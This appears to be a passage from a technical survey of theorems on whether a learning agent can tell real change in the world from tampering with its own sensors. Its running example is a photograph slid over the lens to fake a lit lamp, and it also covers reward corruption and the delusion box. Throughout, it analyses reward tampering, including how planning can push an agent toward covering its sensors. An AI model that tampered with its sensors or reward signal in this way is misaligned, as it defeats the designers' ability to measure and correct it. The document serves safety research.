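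This is good evidence that an informed prior can fill in what a few trajectories leave open. It doesn't help with a perfect fake, because the observations are equally likely under the film and the lamp, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. A schema with a field for the lamp but none for a photograph or film would exclude S even before the first observation.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that infer the intended reward function from a user's feedback. Such an agent needs a rule giving the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible reward function. The agent can't learn this rule from its data, because the intended reward never appears there, so the designer has to supply it.

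### The theorem on corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general result of this kind. In their setting, the agent sees the state of the world but not its true reward. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

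"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best agent that knows the environment. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

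The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives the same data in both, so it behaves the same way. Suppose it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original environment, where the best and worst possible totals are M and m.

- In the original, its regret is M − G.
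- In the mirror image, it collects t − G and the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is half of M − m or more. For example, if totals between 0 and 100 are possible, an agent that earns 90 in one world earns 10 in its mirror image, so its regrets are 10 and 90. Applying this to the environment with the largest M − m proves the theorem.

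Assuming that any corruption is possible is extreme, because observed reward then need not have any connection to true reward, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising. Their next theorem is more worrying because it holds even when only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Under these conditions, they construct a class of environments in which an agent that maximises expected true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step. The agent explores every state and settles on the one that looks best given its prior, but it cannot find out that this state is corrupt.

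In both theorems, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. With richer feedback, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can reach every state. It can then learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if each state's reward is observable either from a state that is guaranteed to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right.

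A case with two states, at most one of them corrupt, shows why it matters whether states report on each other. If both states report that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1, those rewards must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. If each state reports only its own reward, and the reports are again 0 and 1, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

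The limit q is an assumption about the sensors. Without it, the impossibility still holds, because the agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. The limit can also be too high to help. If the state of the lamp's world includes whether the photograph is in place, half of all states are corrupt, so 2q equals the total number of states and no majority is large enough. The agent then needs a safe state, and *release* leads to one only if the designer can guarantee that nothing else is covering the lens.

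## What identifiability theorems guarantee about learned latent variables

Even when the data are enough to distinguish tampering from a real change, a trained encoder may mix the two in its latent variables. Identifiability theorems limit how much mixing is possible for an ideal learner, one with unlimited data and perfect training. They guarantee that its latent variables differ from the true hidden variables only by a transformation from a stated class.

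Most of these theorems are about continuous variables, so suppose the lamp has a dimmer. The hidden state is now s = (L, C), where L is the lamp's brightness and C is the position of a cover in front of the lens. Applying the observation map g and then the encoder f gives the combined map h(s) = f(g(s)) from hidden state to latent variables. A perfect encoder would give h(s) = s, but the theorems guarantee only a weaker relation between h(s) and s.

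| Allowed change | Possible latent variables for (L, C) | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | (−2C, 3L) | the order, units and signs |
| Permutation and componentwise invertible change | (C³, eᴸ) | the order, and the scale of each variable, which may be curved |
| Rotation, including mirror images | ((L − C)/√2, (L + C)/√2) | the angle, so each latent variable may mix lamp and cover |
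| Any invertible change | (L + C³, C) | everything except that no information is lost |

Much of the theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, a learner can recover the sources up to permutation and rescaling. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) credits this result to Comon (1994).

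### Independence is not enough

A camera mixes its sources nonlinearly, so a learner can find latent variables that are independent of each other but don't match the sources. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the counterexample to Darmois in 1952, with a slight generalisation by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, o₁ and o₂. Let the first latent variable be the percentile of o₁ among all pictures, and the second be the percentile of o₂ among pictures with the same o₁. The second is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of o₁, so the two are independent. But if o₁ equals L + C, the first latent variable tracks the sum of lamp and cover rather than either one. Starting with o₂ gives a different pair, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes, and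 the data don't favour either pair.

Another construction uses maps that mix the hidden variables but leave their distribution unchanged. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes these maps in general form. Suppose L and C are independent standard Gaussian variables, and a swirl rotates each point (L, C) around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The probability density depends only on that distance, and the swirl preserves both the distance and area, so the swirled pair (L′, C′) has the same distribution as (L, C), and L′ and C′ are also independent. One model generates pictures from (L, C), while another starts with (L′, C′), undoes the swirl, and then generates pictures in the same way. The two models are observationally equivalent to a learner that sees only separate pictures.

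*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this problem is general. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many models with entangled variables produce the same pictures. Latent variables that match one of these models must be entangled relative to another, and more data can't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem ignores any special structure in the process that generates real pictures, and the positive results all assume some structure of this kind.

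### Structure that restores identifiability

Time is the most obvious source of structure, since an agent sees a sequence of pictures. If L and C each change by their own rule, L′ and C′ do not, because the next value of L′ depends on both. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gave early conditions under which a learner can use such differences, and *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) proves that the hidden variables can be recovered up to permutation and componentwise transformation. Roughly, the hidden variables must be independent of each other given the past, and the past must influence them in enough different ways.

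An auxiliary variable is an extra observation, such as a time stamp or a class label, on which the distribution of the hidden variables depends. The swirl keeps the variables independent only because L and C vary equally. If the lamp varies twice as much at night and the learner knows the hour, the same swirl makes the night-time variables dependent, so the learner can reject it.

In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) apply theorems of this kind to a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures or video by removing noise. They leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a small map from its internal representation to a few latent variables. Under the older theorems' assumptions, this map recovers the hidden variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, and it preserves which variables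 influence which at the next step. Sandilya and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't extend to every training method that pulls the latent variables of similar contexts together. When the assumptions hold only roughly, each latent variable may be a mixture of several hidden ones.

Interventions help because when an action affects only some hidden variables, the others still follow their usual rule. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) shows that a learner can use this to recover the unaffected variables as a block, up to an invertible transformation. It can also recover the affected ones if the encoder is invertible and the variables are independent given the previous step. In the lamp example, *repair* would affect only L, and *press* under hypothesis S (the button slides a photograph in front of the lens) would affect only C.

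*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) builds on the related assumption of sparse mechanisms, meaning that each action and each past variable influences only a few hidden variables. Under this assumption, a learner can prefer the model with the fewest connections. After the swirl, both *repair* and *press* affect both variables, so the swirled model needs more connections than the true one.

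### Why curved features lose to straight ones

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves an identifiability theorem for LeJEPA, a training method that researchers already use on images and video. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar latent variables to two related observations, such as neighbouring frames, without reconstructing pixels. To rule out an encoder that gives every observation the same output, LeJEPA adds a training term that pushes the latent variables towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which they are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

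In the world of the theorem, the N hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians, and each one drifts by the rule

s′ = ρ · s + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values at neighbouring steps. The observation map can be any invertible function. The encoder minimises the average squared distance between h(s) and h(s′) while h(s) keeps its standard Gaussian distribution. Because this constraint fixes the average length of h(s), the squared distance equals

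2N − 2 · (sum of the correlations between each latent variable and its next value).

The best encoder is therefore the one whose latent variables are most strongly correlated across time.

If ρ = 0.9, a latent variable equal to L has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. A latent variable equal to L² has a correlation of ρ² = 0.81. Given L, the expected value of L′², where L′ is the next brightness, is ρ²L² + (1 − ρ²), so the square's expected deviation from its mean of 1 shrinks by a factor of ρ² at each step. The product L · C also has a correlation of 0.81, because each variable contributes a factor of 0.9. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into uncorrelated pieces called Hermite polynomials, and a piece of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ across one step, so a cubic piece has a correlation of 0.729.

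If a latent variable gets a fraction w₁ of its variance from linear pieces, w₂ from quadratic pieces and so on, its correlation across time is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

A variable that is 80 percent linear and 20 percent quadratic reaches a correlation of 0.882. Only a purely linear one reaches 0.9, so at the optimum every latent variable is a linear function of the hidden state. The latent variables must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, so h(s) = Qs for some orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The swirl satisfies the Gaussian constraint, but it is nonlinear, so it lowers the correlation and the encoder does better by undoing it.

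Perfect training isn't essential. Suppose the loss is δ above the value that a linear encoder would reach, and the covariance matrix of the latent variables is within ε of the ideal one. Klindt and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between h(s) and some rotation of s is then at most

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.06. With the same δ and ε, it rises to 0.71 for ρ = 0.99, because ρ and ρ² are so close that the encoder incurs very little penalty for using a curved feature.

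The Gaussian assumption matters more. Klindt and colleagues show that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only the Gaussian one guarantees linear recovery. In the others, the most predictable feature of a hidden variable still always increases or always decreases with it, but not linearly. They argue that many relevant variables are nearly Gaussian because they are sums of small influences, though they call this an argument rather than evidence. The assumption may suit the position of a robot arm, but it hardly suits a lamp that is either on or off. Tampering also makes independence doubtful, because an agent that covers the lens whenever the lamp is dark makes C depend on L.

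### Adding actions

The world of that theorem has no actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add them. The hidden state now follows

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + noise,

where the matrices A and B describe the effects of the current state and of the action. The states, actions and noise are all Gaussian, and the overall distribution of states stays the same over time. The learner consists of an encoder and a predictor, which takes the latent variables and the action and predicts the next latent variables. Training minimises the squared prediction error, again with the latent variables constrained to a standard Gaussian distribution.

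The theorem has two conditions, each of which requires a quantity called a margin to be positive. The *representation margin* γ concerns the encoder. Let R be the covariance matrix of A s + B a, the part of the next state that is predictable from the current state and action. Each hidden variable has variance 1, so the eigenvalues of R give the predictable share of the variance along perpendicular directions of the state space. The margin is

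γ = (smallest eigenvalue of R) − (largest eigenvalue of R)².

The first term is the predictable share of the least predictable direction, and the second is the largest predictable share any curved feature can have. If γ is positive, every straight feature is more predictable than every curved one, and the argument from Hermite polynomials holds.

- With eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.7, γ = 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, so the condition holds.
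- With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.7, γ = 0.7 − 0.81 = −0.11, so it doesn't.

Klindt and colleagues assume that all eigenvalues equal ρ², so γ = ρ² − ρ⁴ is always positive. The proof can fail when some hidden variables are much more predictable than others. Tampering can easily create such a difference, because a cover stays where the agent puts it, while the lamp may burn out at any time. Suppose the eigenvalue is 0.9 for the cover and 0.7 for the lamp. The square of the cover's position is then 81 percent predictable, and the lamp's brightness only 70 percent. The proof no longer rules out an encoder that uses a latent variable to represent a curved function of the cover's position and leaves out the lamp.

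Training would not necessarily produce such an encoder. The square of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian, so the constraint on the latent variables rules out the simplest version. In simulations, Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that the errors changed smoothly as γ passed through zero, and they conclude that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. A small positive γ still gives only a weak guarantee, because their bound on the encoder's error grows in proportion to 1/γ. With γ = 0.06, the bound is about two and a half times as large as with two variables at ρ = 0.9, where γ is 0.15.

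The *transition margin*, which concerns the predictor, is the variance that remains in the agent's actions once the state is known, measured in the direction in which the actions vary least. Suppose the true rule for a single variable is s′ = 0.5s + 0.4a plus noise, and the agent always chooses a = s. The transition margin is then 0, because the state determines the action. The data follow s′ = 0.9s plus noise, which the rule s′ = 0.1s + 0.8a fits equally well. But if the agent chooses a = 0 when s = 1, the true rule predicts 0.5 and the other predicts 0.1.

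If both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimise the loss recover the hidden state and the average effect of every action, up to one common rotation. But a small transition margin makes approximate results unreliable. For any small error δ on the agent's usual actions, Zhang, Guan and colleagues construct a predictor whose error on a wider range of actions is δ divided by the margin. If the agent adds exploration noise with standard deviation 0.1 to an otherwise fixed rule, the margin is 0.01, so this predictor's error is a hundred times larger on the wider range. Not every trained predictor will be this inaccurate, but a low training loss doesn't rule it out.

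### What a covered lens does to these theorems

Both 2026 theorems assume the observation map is invertible, so each picture comes from exactly one hidden state. Sandilya and colleagues assume the same of the map from hidden state to the diffusion model's representation. Whether a camera meets this assumption depends on the kind of tampering.

If a lamp has brightness L and a filter lets through a fraction T of its light, a sensor that measures only the filtered lamp reads L · T. A bright lamp behind a dark filter can then look the same as a dim lamp behind a clear one. If the picture also shows a white wall in steady daylight through the same filter, the wall's brightness in the picture gives T, and dividing by T gives L. The observation map is then invertible, so an ideal encoder can recover both the lamp's brightness and the filter's effect. A theorem that assumes invertibility can therefore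 cover tampering that distorts the picture.

At T = 0 this breaks down, because the picture is black for every value of L. A photograph in front of the lens has the same effect with a more convincing picture. If w is the state of the world and c = 1 means that the lens is covered, then

g(w, 1) = g(w′, 1) for any two world states w and w′.

When the lens is covered, the states (w, 1) and (w′, 1) produce the same picture, so any encoder that reads one picture at a time must give them the same latent variables. If h(s) = Qs held, their latent variables would differ, because a rotation maps different points to different points. The theorems' conclusion is therefore false for a covered lens with any such encoder, however long it trains. If ten on-off facts describe the room, all 1,024 of its possible states produce the same picture when the lens is covered.

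Leaving the sensor's condition out of the hidden state doesn't help. The same lamp then produces different pictures at different times, so the observation is no longer a fixed function of the state, which the theorems also require. A cover that lets through a little light doesn't help much either. At T = 0.001 the map is mathematically invertible, but recovering L means multiplying the reading by 1,000, which multiplies any camera noise by the same factor. The theorems of Klindt and colleagues and of Zhang, Guan and colleagues assume an observation without such noise.

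This limitation is well known, although the usual examples involve ordinary obstruction rather than tampering. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* gives the example of a ball hidden behind either a tree or a robot. The picture is the same wherever the ball is hidden, so the theory doesn't cover this situation. *Causal View of Time Series Imputation* (2025) lists blocked objects as a limitation of its method, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues leave partly observed worlds to future work. A covered lens is the extreme case because it hides the whole scene.

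### Recovering the hidden state from history

Someone who saw the ball roll behind the tree knows where it is. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *CaRiNG*, turn this idea into a theorem that doesn't require each picture to reveal the state. They assume that some function m gives the hidden state exactly from the current observation and the k observations before it:

sₜ = m(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋ₖ).

In one example, each picture contains a fading afterimage of the last one, oₜ = sₜ + ½oₜ₋₁. The state can't be computed from one picture alone, but it can from two consecutive pictures, since sₜ = oₜ − ½oₜ₋₁. If some function computes the state from consecutive pictures in this way, and the hidden variables meet conditions on time dependence like those described earlier, the learner recovers those variables up to permutation and componentwise transformation.

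Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with three hidden variables but only two measurements. They scored it by the average correlation between each hidden variable and its matching latent variable. Their encoder, which reads several observations at once, scored 0.93. An earlier method that assumes invertibility scored 0.63, and its correlation for the variable missing from the measurements was just 0.03. The comparison shows that past observations can supply information that a single observation lacks.

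However, this assumption is hard to satisfy when the lens is covered. Suppose the last clear picture showed a lit lamp, the photograph has covered the lens for five steps, and the lamp goes out with probability 0.1 at each step. The lamp is still lit with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and no function of the pictures can determine its state. Earlier pictures can't contain information about a new random change in a hidden variable, so for the function m to exist, the current picture must show that change. With the lens covered, m therefore exists only if the world behind the cover changes predictably and the cover has been in place for no more than k steps.

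The *CaRiNG* encoder also receives observations but not actions, so it lacks the part of the history that distinguishes *repair* from *press*. Chen and colleagues note another restriction, that the number of hidden variables must stay constant, with nothing entering or leaving the scene.

*Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes actions and recovers the belief state instead of the exact state. The belief state depends on the whole history, so covering the lens doesn't make it ambiguous. The probability that the lamp behind the photograph is lit would fall from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 over three steps, and an ideal model could represent these probabilities exactly.

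Their method splits the model into a state part and a noise part, such as a distracting background. Their result requires three conditions:

- For any two different states, some policy earns different rewards from them.
- The two parts together reproduce the probabilities of the next observation, and the noise part has no influence on the future of the state part.
- The state part alone is enough to compute the reward.

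Under these conditions, the model recovers the state part up to an invertible transformation and separates it from the noise. This helps with a flickering background, but less with tampering. The noise part doesn't respond directly to the agent's actions, so a photograph that the agent moves with a button belongs in the state part, together with the lamp. The theorem allows the learned state to mix the photograph and the lamp in any invertible way.

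The conditions also depend on where the reward comes from. Suppose the reward is one point for a bright picture and the photograph is glued to the lens. Every policy then earns the same reward whether the lamp is lit or dark, so the first condition fails unless the model treats the two states as one. If the reward came from the true state of the lamp, training would favor a model that tracks it, but the designer would then already have a measurement of the lamp that the photograph doesn't affect.

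*Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses future as well as past observations to recover hidden variables. The simplest case uses three neighbouring observations, which are independent of each other given the hidden state at the middle step. If the hidden variables form n layers, with slow ones such as the season driving fast ones such as the day's weather, the method needs 2n + 1 observations. The observations can contain random noise, which earlier theorems mostly excluded. The basic theorem recovers the hidden variables up to any invertible transformation. Further assumptions about sparse connections make it possible to separate the layers and then the individual variables.

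If the agent sometimes chooses *release*, later pictures can provide information missing from the current one. But Li and colleagues also require that any two different hidden states give different distributions for the current observation. They say this condition is easy to meet, and it may be in their example of interest rates and stock prices. The example of the lamp behind the photograph violates it, just as it violated the similar condition of Zhang, Amin and colleagues for finite POMDPs. Li and colleagues' theorem allows for blurred observations, but not for a variable that has disappeared from the current observation altogether.

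### Which direction is the lamp

Even if every condition of the 2026 theorems holds and training succeeds perfectly, the encoder may return the latent variables (L − C)/√2 and (L + C)/√2, which are the lamp variable L and the cover variable C rotated by 45 degrees. A designer who notices that the second one rises when the lamp gets brighter might use it as the reward. Raising either L or C by 1 would then add 0.71 points, so the agent could gain as much reward by moving the cover as by turning up the lamp. The designer could not detect this problem from the training loss, because Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that every rotation reaches the same minimum.

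The learned dynamics can sometimes narrow the choice. Suppose the lamp and the cover evolve separately without any actions, and the eigenvalues of R are 0.8 for the lamp and 0.7 for the cover. The lamp's brightness then keeps √0.8, or about 0.89, of its deviation from the average at each step, and the cover keeps about 0.84. In the rotated latent space, the designer can look for the two directions in which the predictor shrinks deviations without turning them. These are the lamp and the cover, but the designer still needs to know that the lamp's deviations shrink more slowly. A larger difference between the two rates makes the directions easier to tell apart, but it also makes it harder to keep the representation margin positive.

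Theorems that guarantee recovery up to permutation and componentwise transformation avoid the mixing, because the lamp and the cover each get their own latent variable. But the theorems don't determine which variable is which, or whether a higher value means a brighter lamp or a darker one. Cao and colleagues argue that an agent needs to recover the state only up to an invertible transformation to find an optimal policy. This is right for an agent that already receives the intended reward, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to write that reward in terms of the latent variables.

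Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the learned latent variables gives the same plans as planning with the true state, but only for costs that stay the same when the state rotates. The brightness of the lamp doesn't stay the same, since a quarter turn exchanges L and C. The distance to a goal does, provided the current state and the goal rotate together. A designer could supply a picture of the lit lamp through a clear lens and reward the agent for getting close to it in latent space. As long as the observation map is invertible, this works without labeling the latent variables, and covering the lens takes the agent further from the goal. But if the photograph reproduces the goal picture exactly, an encoder that reads single pictures gives both the same latent variables, and the distance to the goal is zero.

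## What the agent's actions and extra sensors can reveal

An encoder that processes one image at a time can't distinguish a lit lamp from a perfect photograph of one. But an agent can act and observe how its observations change, and it may have other sensors that the photograph doesn't affect.

### Changes that a movement can cancel

In a chapter of *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the website Superphysics reproduces, Henri Poincaré argued that someone who knew no geometry could tell a change of position from a change of state by whether moving can cancel it. If a lamp slides a metre to the left and the observer then steps a metre to the left, the original view of the lamp returns, so the lamp has changed its position. If the lamp goes out, no step brings the view back, so its state has changed. Poincaré stresses that we can learn only by experiment whether such compensation is possible.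 It sometimes is, mostly with solid bodies, which move as a whole.

Now suppose the camera is on wheels. A photograph fixed to the lens travels with the camera, so no movement cancels it, and its arrival counts as a change of state. A lamp coming on also counts as a change of state, so the criterion can't distinguish the tampering from the event it imitates. Counting every action as a movement doesn't help, because *release* cancels the photograph but an off switch would cancel a lit lamp too.

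Movement can also expose the photograph, because when the camera moves left, a real lamp shifts right in the picture, while a photograph fixed to the lens stays where it is. An image that stays still shows that something is in front of the lens, but not whether the lamp behind it is lit. A screen that redraws its image to match the camera's position would pass this test.

### Inferring space from unlabelled signals

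Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, describe a procedure that works much like a numerical version of Poincaré's criterion. A simulated organism that doesn't know what its inputs and outputs mean uses it to find the number of dimensions of the space around it. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, developed a more robust version and tested it on a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. The algorithm sends out 300 motor numbers and receives 300 sensory numbers, each a random mixture of the underlying signals, so it can't tell an eye from a whisker. It then takes three steps:

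1. While the environment stays still, it varies the motor commands slightly and records the directions in which the sensory numbers change. It finds 14 independent directions.
2. It holds the motor commands fixed while the environment moves. It finds 27 directions, because nine light sources each move in three dimensions.
3. It combines the two sets. If they had nothing in common, they would span 41 dimensions, but they span only 35. The other six are changes that both the body and the environment can produce.

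These six are the movements of a rigid body in space, three translations and three rotations. The algorithm found motor commands that move the whole head in these ways, without being given any information about what a head is.

The simulated rat can also narrow its eyelids and pupils, which is a mild form of covering the lens. Of the 14 directions that the body controls, eight are not shared with the environment. Six are eye rotations, and two are the amounts of light entering each eye. In this simulation, the procedure therefore separates a partly closed eye from a change in the scene.

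The procedure succeeds because the lights in this world move but never dim. If they could all dim together, and closing an eyelid weakened the light on every cell in the eye by the same proportion, partly closing both eyes would have exactly the same effect as dimming the lights. The environment would then have 28 directions, the combined span would still be 35, and the shared part would grow from six to seven. The procedure would count closing the eyes as a change that the outside world can also produce. It can therefore separate a change in the sensors from a change in the scene only if no change in the scene would produce the same readings, and a photograph of a lit lamp is designed to produce the same readings as a real one.

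Philipona and colleagues also assume that the sensors reveal every change in the environment while the body keeps still. A fully covered eye violates this assumption. The first two steps also need periods in which only the body moves or only the environment does, and an agent in an ordinary room would need some way to recognise them.

Even when the method works, it doesn't show that the scene is real. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* argues that an agent can form the notion of space just from sensory changes it can cancel by moving, whether or not a physical space exists. A delusion box that adjusts its images to the agent's movements would produce these changes.

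### Control doesn't label a variable

An agent can also use its actions to separate variables within the scene. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) gives the example of a desk lamp with two switches, one for power and one for colour. The agent can isolate the property that a switch controls by comparing what happens after it flips the switch with what happens after it does nothing.

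Their method learns the ratio of the next observation's probability after an action to its probability after no action. Suppose that a dark lamp comes on with probability 0.8 after *repair*, but with probability 0.01 if the agent does nothing. The ratio is 80 if the lamp is lit at the next step and about 0.2 if it is dark. The cover in front of the lens moves the same way whether the agent chooses *repair* or does nothing, so its probability cancels, and the ratio depends only on the lamp. A latent variable that carries this ratio therefore need not include the cover.

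Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that an ideal learner recovers the controllable variables, except that it may reorder them and transform each one separately. They assume that the observation map is invertible, that some action affects each variable noticeably, and that the learned effect of each action involves only one latent variable. They suggest, but don't prove, that their training method favours solutions that meet this last condition. In three small visual worlds, the method recovered the controllable variables from pixels better than the methods they compared it with.

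But control doesn't show whether a variable belongs to the sensor or to the world. *Repair* controls the lamp and *press* controls the photograph, so the method would treat both as controllable variables without labelling either. Likewise, the colour switch could change the bulb or slide an amber filter over the lens. If only the lamp is in view, both produce the same pictures.

Even with more objects in view, a designer can't identify a filter over the lens just by finding a variable that changes the appearance of everything at once, because a sunset does this too. A better clue is whether the variable affects anything besides the picture. A lit lamp warms the room and a filter doesn't, although this helps only if the agent can measure the warmth. A lamp that the agent can't switch, repair or break isn't controllable, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even if the designer cares about it.

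### Why the model needs examples of tampering

All these methods learn from what the agent does. If *press* never occurs in the training data, models with completely different predictions about the button fit the data equally well. This is the extreme case of the small action margin in the theorem of Zhang, Guan and colleagues. They relate the margin to a classical rule of system identification that inputs must vary enough to reveal their effects.

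A trained network will still predict something for *press*, because it generalises from the actions it has seen. In its data, a bright picture has always gone with a lit lamp, so the encoder will probably treat the first fake picture like the others and represent the lamp as lit. If a reward is attached to that latent variable, the agent will then receive it for the photograph.

Planning makes this worse, because a planner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward. If there are 100 untried actions and the model has an independent 1 percent chance of badly overrating each one, the chance that it badly overrates at least one is 63 percent. The planner will tend to pick an overrated action. An agent that has never tampered with its sensors may therefore start because its model wrongly predicts a high reward for doing so.

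A few trials may not be enough if they all occur in the same situation. An agent that presses the button only when the lamp is already lit usually sees a bright picture before, during and after the press, however the button works. The trials also have to include *release*, because the agent can learn nothing about the mechanism from pressing alone.

### Where the examples could come from

Designers would prefer that an agent never tamper, but a model trained without tampering can't predict its effects. If the agent is allowed to explore while its reward still depends on the picture, *press* earns more reward than *repair*, so the trials that improve the model also train the agent to press.

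Withholding reward during the trials removes this effect, as in Hibbard's training period. But the model then contains accurate knowledge of how to make the picture bright, and a planner whose utility depends on its observations would use that knowledge to tamper. The data therefore help only if the reward already depends on the right variable, or if the designer keeps the agent from acting until it does.

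Demonstrations are one way to collect data without having the agent explore. A person or a script can press the button, release it and repair the lamp, and the model can learn from the recording. Ordinary demonstrations are less useful because a competent demonstrator has no reason to cover the camera.

Actions may still show which variables matter. In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn both to predict a scene and to imitate a demonstrator's actions. To stack two blocks, a robot needs to know where they are, but not what the tablecloth looks like. Cheng and colleagues prove that fitting the demonstrations doesn't by itself keep the tablecloth out of the latent variables that produce the actions. If the learner also keeps the number of connections between latent variables and actions as small as the true number, and some further conditions hold, it recovers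 the variables that cause the actions as a group, separate from the rest. This works even if the tablecloth's appearance is correlated with the blocks' positions.

For the lamp, the result would depend on what the demonstrator reacts to. Someone standing in the room repairs the lamp whenever it is out, whatever the camera shows. Only the lamp affects their actions, so the theorem separates it from the cover. Someone watching the camera's pictures from another room repairs the lamp only when the picture is dark. Their actions depend on both the lamp and the cover, so the theorem allows the two to be mixed. The theorem also assumes an invertible observation map, which excludes a photograph over the lens.

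In a simulation, the agent can tamper with its sensors repeatedly without harm, even in ways it couldn't undo in reality, and the designer can read the lamp's true state from the program. But the simulation contains only the kinds of tampering that somebody thought to include, so a model that has learned about simulated photographs may not recognise a reflection or an altered video file.

In supervised trials, which use the real sensors, a person watches the lamp directly while the agent presses and releases the button, and records whether the lamp is lit. For a single button whose effect the agent can undo, this is probably the best of the three methods, because a few trials can establish what the button does. But twenty covers can be combined in about a million ways, so the model has to generalise from a small fraction of them. If the covers act independently, trying each one separately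 may be enough, but the designer would need a reason to believe that they do.

### Recovering the state from partly corrupted sensors

Extra sensors can sometimes make it possible to tell tampering from real change without knowing how the tampering works. Engineers have studied this because of attacks on industrial control systems, such as the one that spilled a million litres of sewage in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. In their work an outside attacker alters the readings, whereas the concern here is that the agent itself will alter them.

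Suppose five light meters measure a lamp that loses half its brightness at each step. Each meter alone is enough to determine the brightness. The lamp starts at a brightness of 8, and an attacker has corrupted two of the meters.

| Meters | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (intact) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 (corrupted) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both rows are plausible readings for a fading lamp. But if the lamp had started at 6, three of the five meters would have to be corrupted, and if it had started at any value other than 6 or 8, all five would. A designer who knows that at most two are corrupted can therefore conclude that the lamp started at 8. With four meters, two of them corrupted, the readings would be split evenly between the two rows, and the designer couldn't tell which was correct.

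The general result is due to Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They consider a linear system

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ, yₜ = C xₜ + eₜ,

where x is the hidden state, y lists the readings, and e is the attacker's change to them. The entries of e are zero for intact sensors and can be any numbers for corrupted ones. The designer knows A and C but not which sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the designer can recover the state from T steps despite any s corrupted sensors if and only if, for every nonzero vector z,

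the number of sensors with a nonzero entry in at least one of Cz, CAz, …, CAᵀ⁻¹z is greater than 2s.

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and the condition counts the sensors that would respond to it. If only 2s sensors respond, the attacker can make s of them report the first state while the other s report the second. Either state then fits the readings if s sensors are corrupted. If more than 2s respond, any wrong state would require more than s corrupted sensors to fit the readings, so the designer can reject it.

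*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check: the state must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed. A state is observable if the readings over time are enough to calculate it. If two of the five meters are corrupted (s = 2), removing any four leaves one, which is enough. If three are corrupted, the condition requires removing six meters, more than there are. No system can meet the condition once half or more of its sensors are corrupted.

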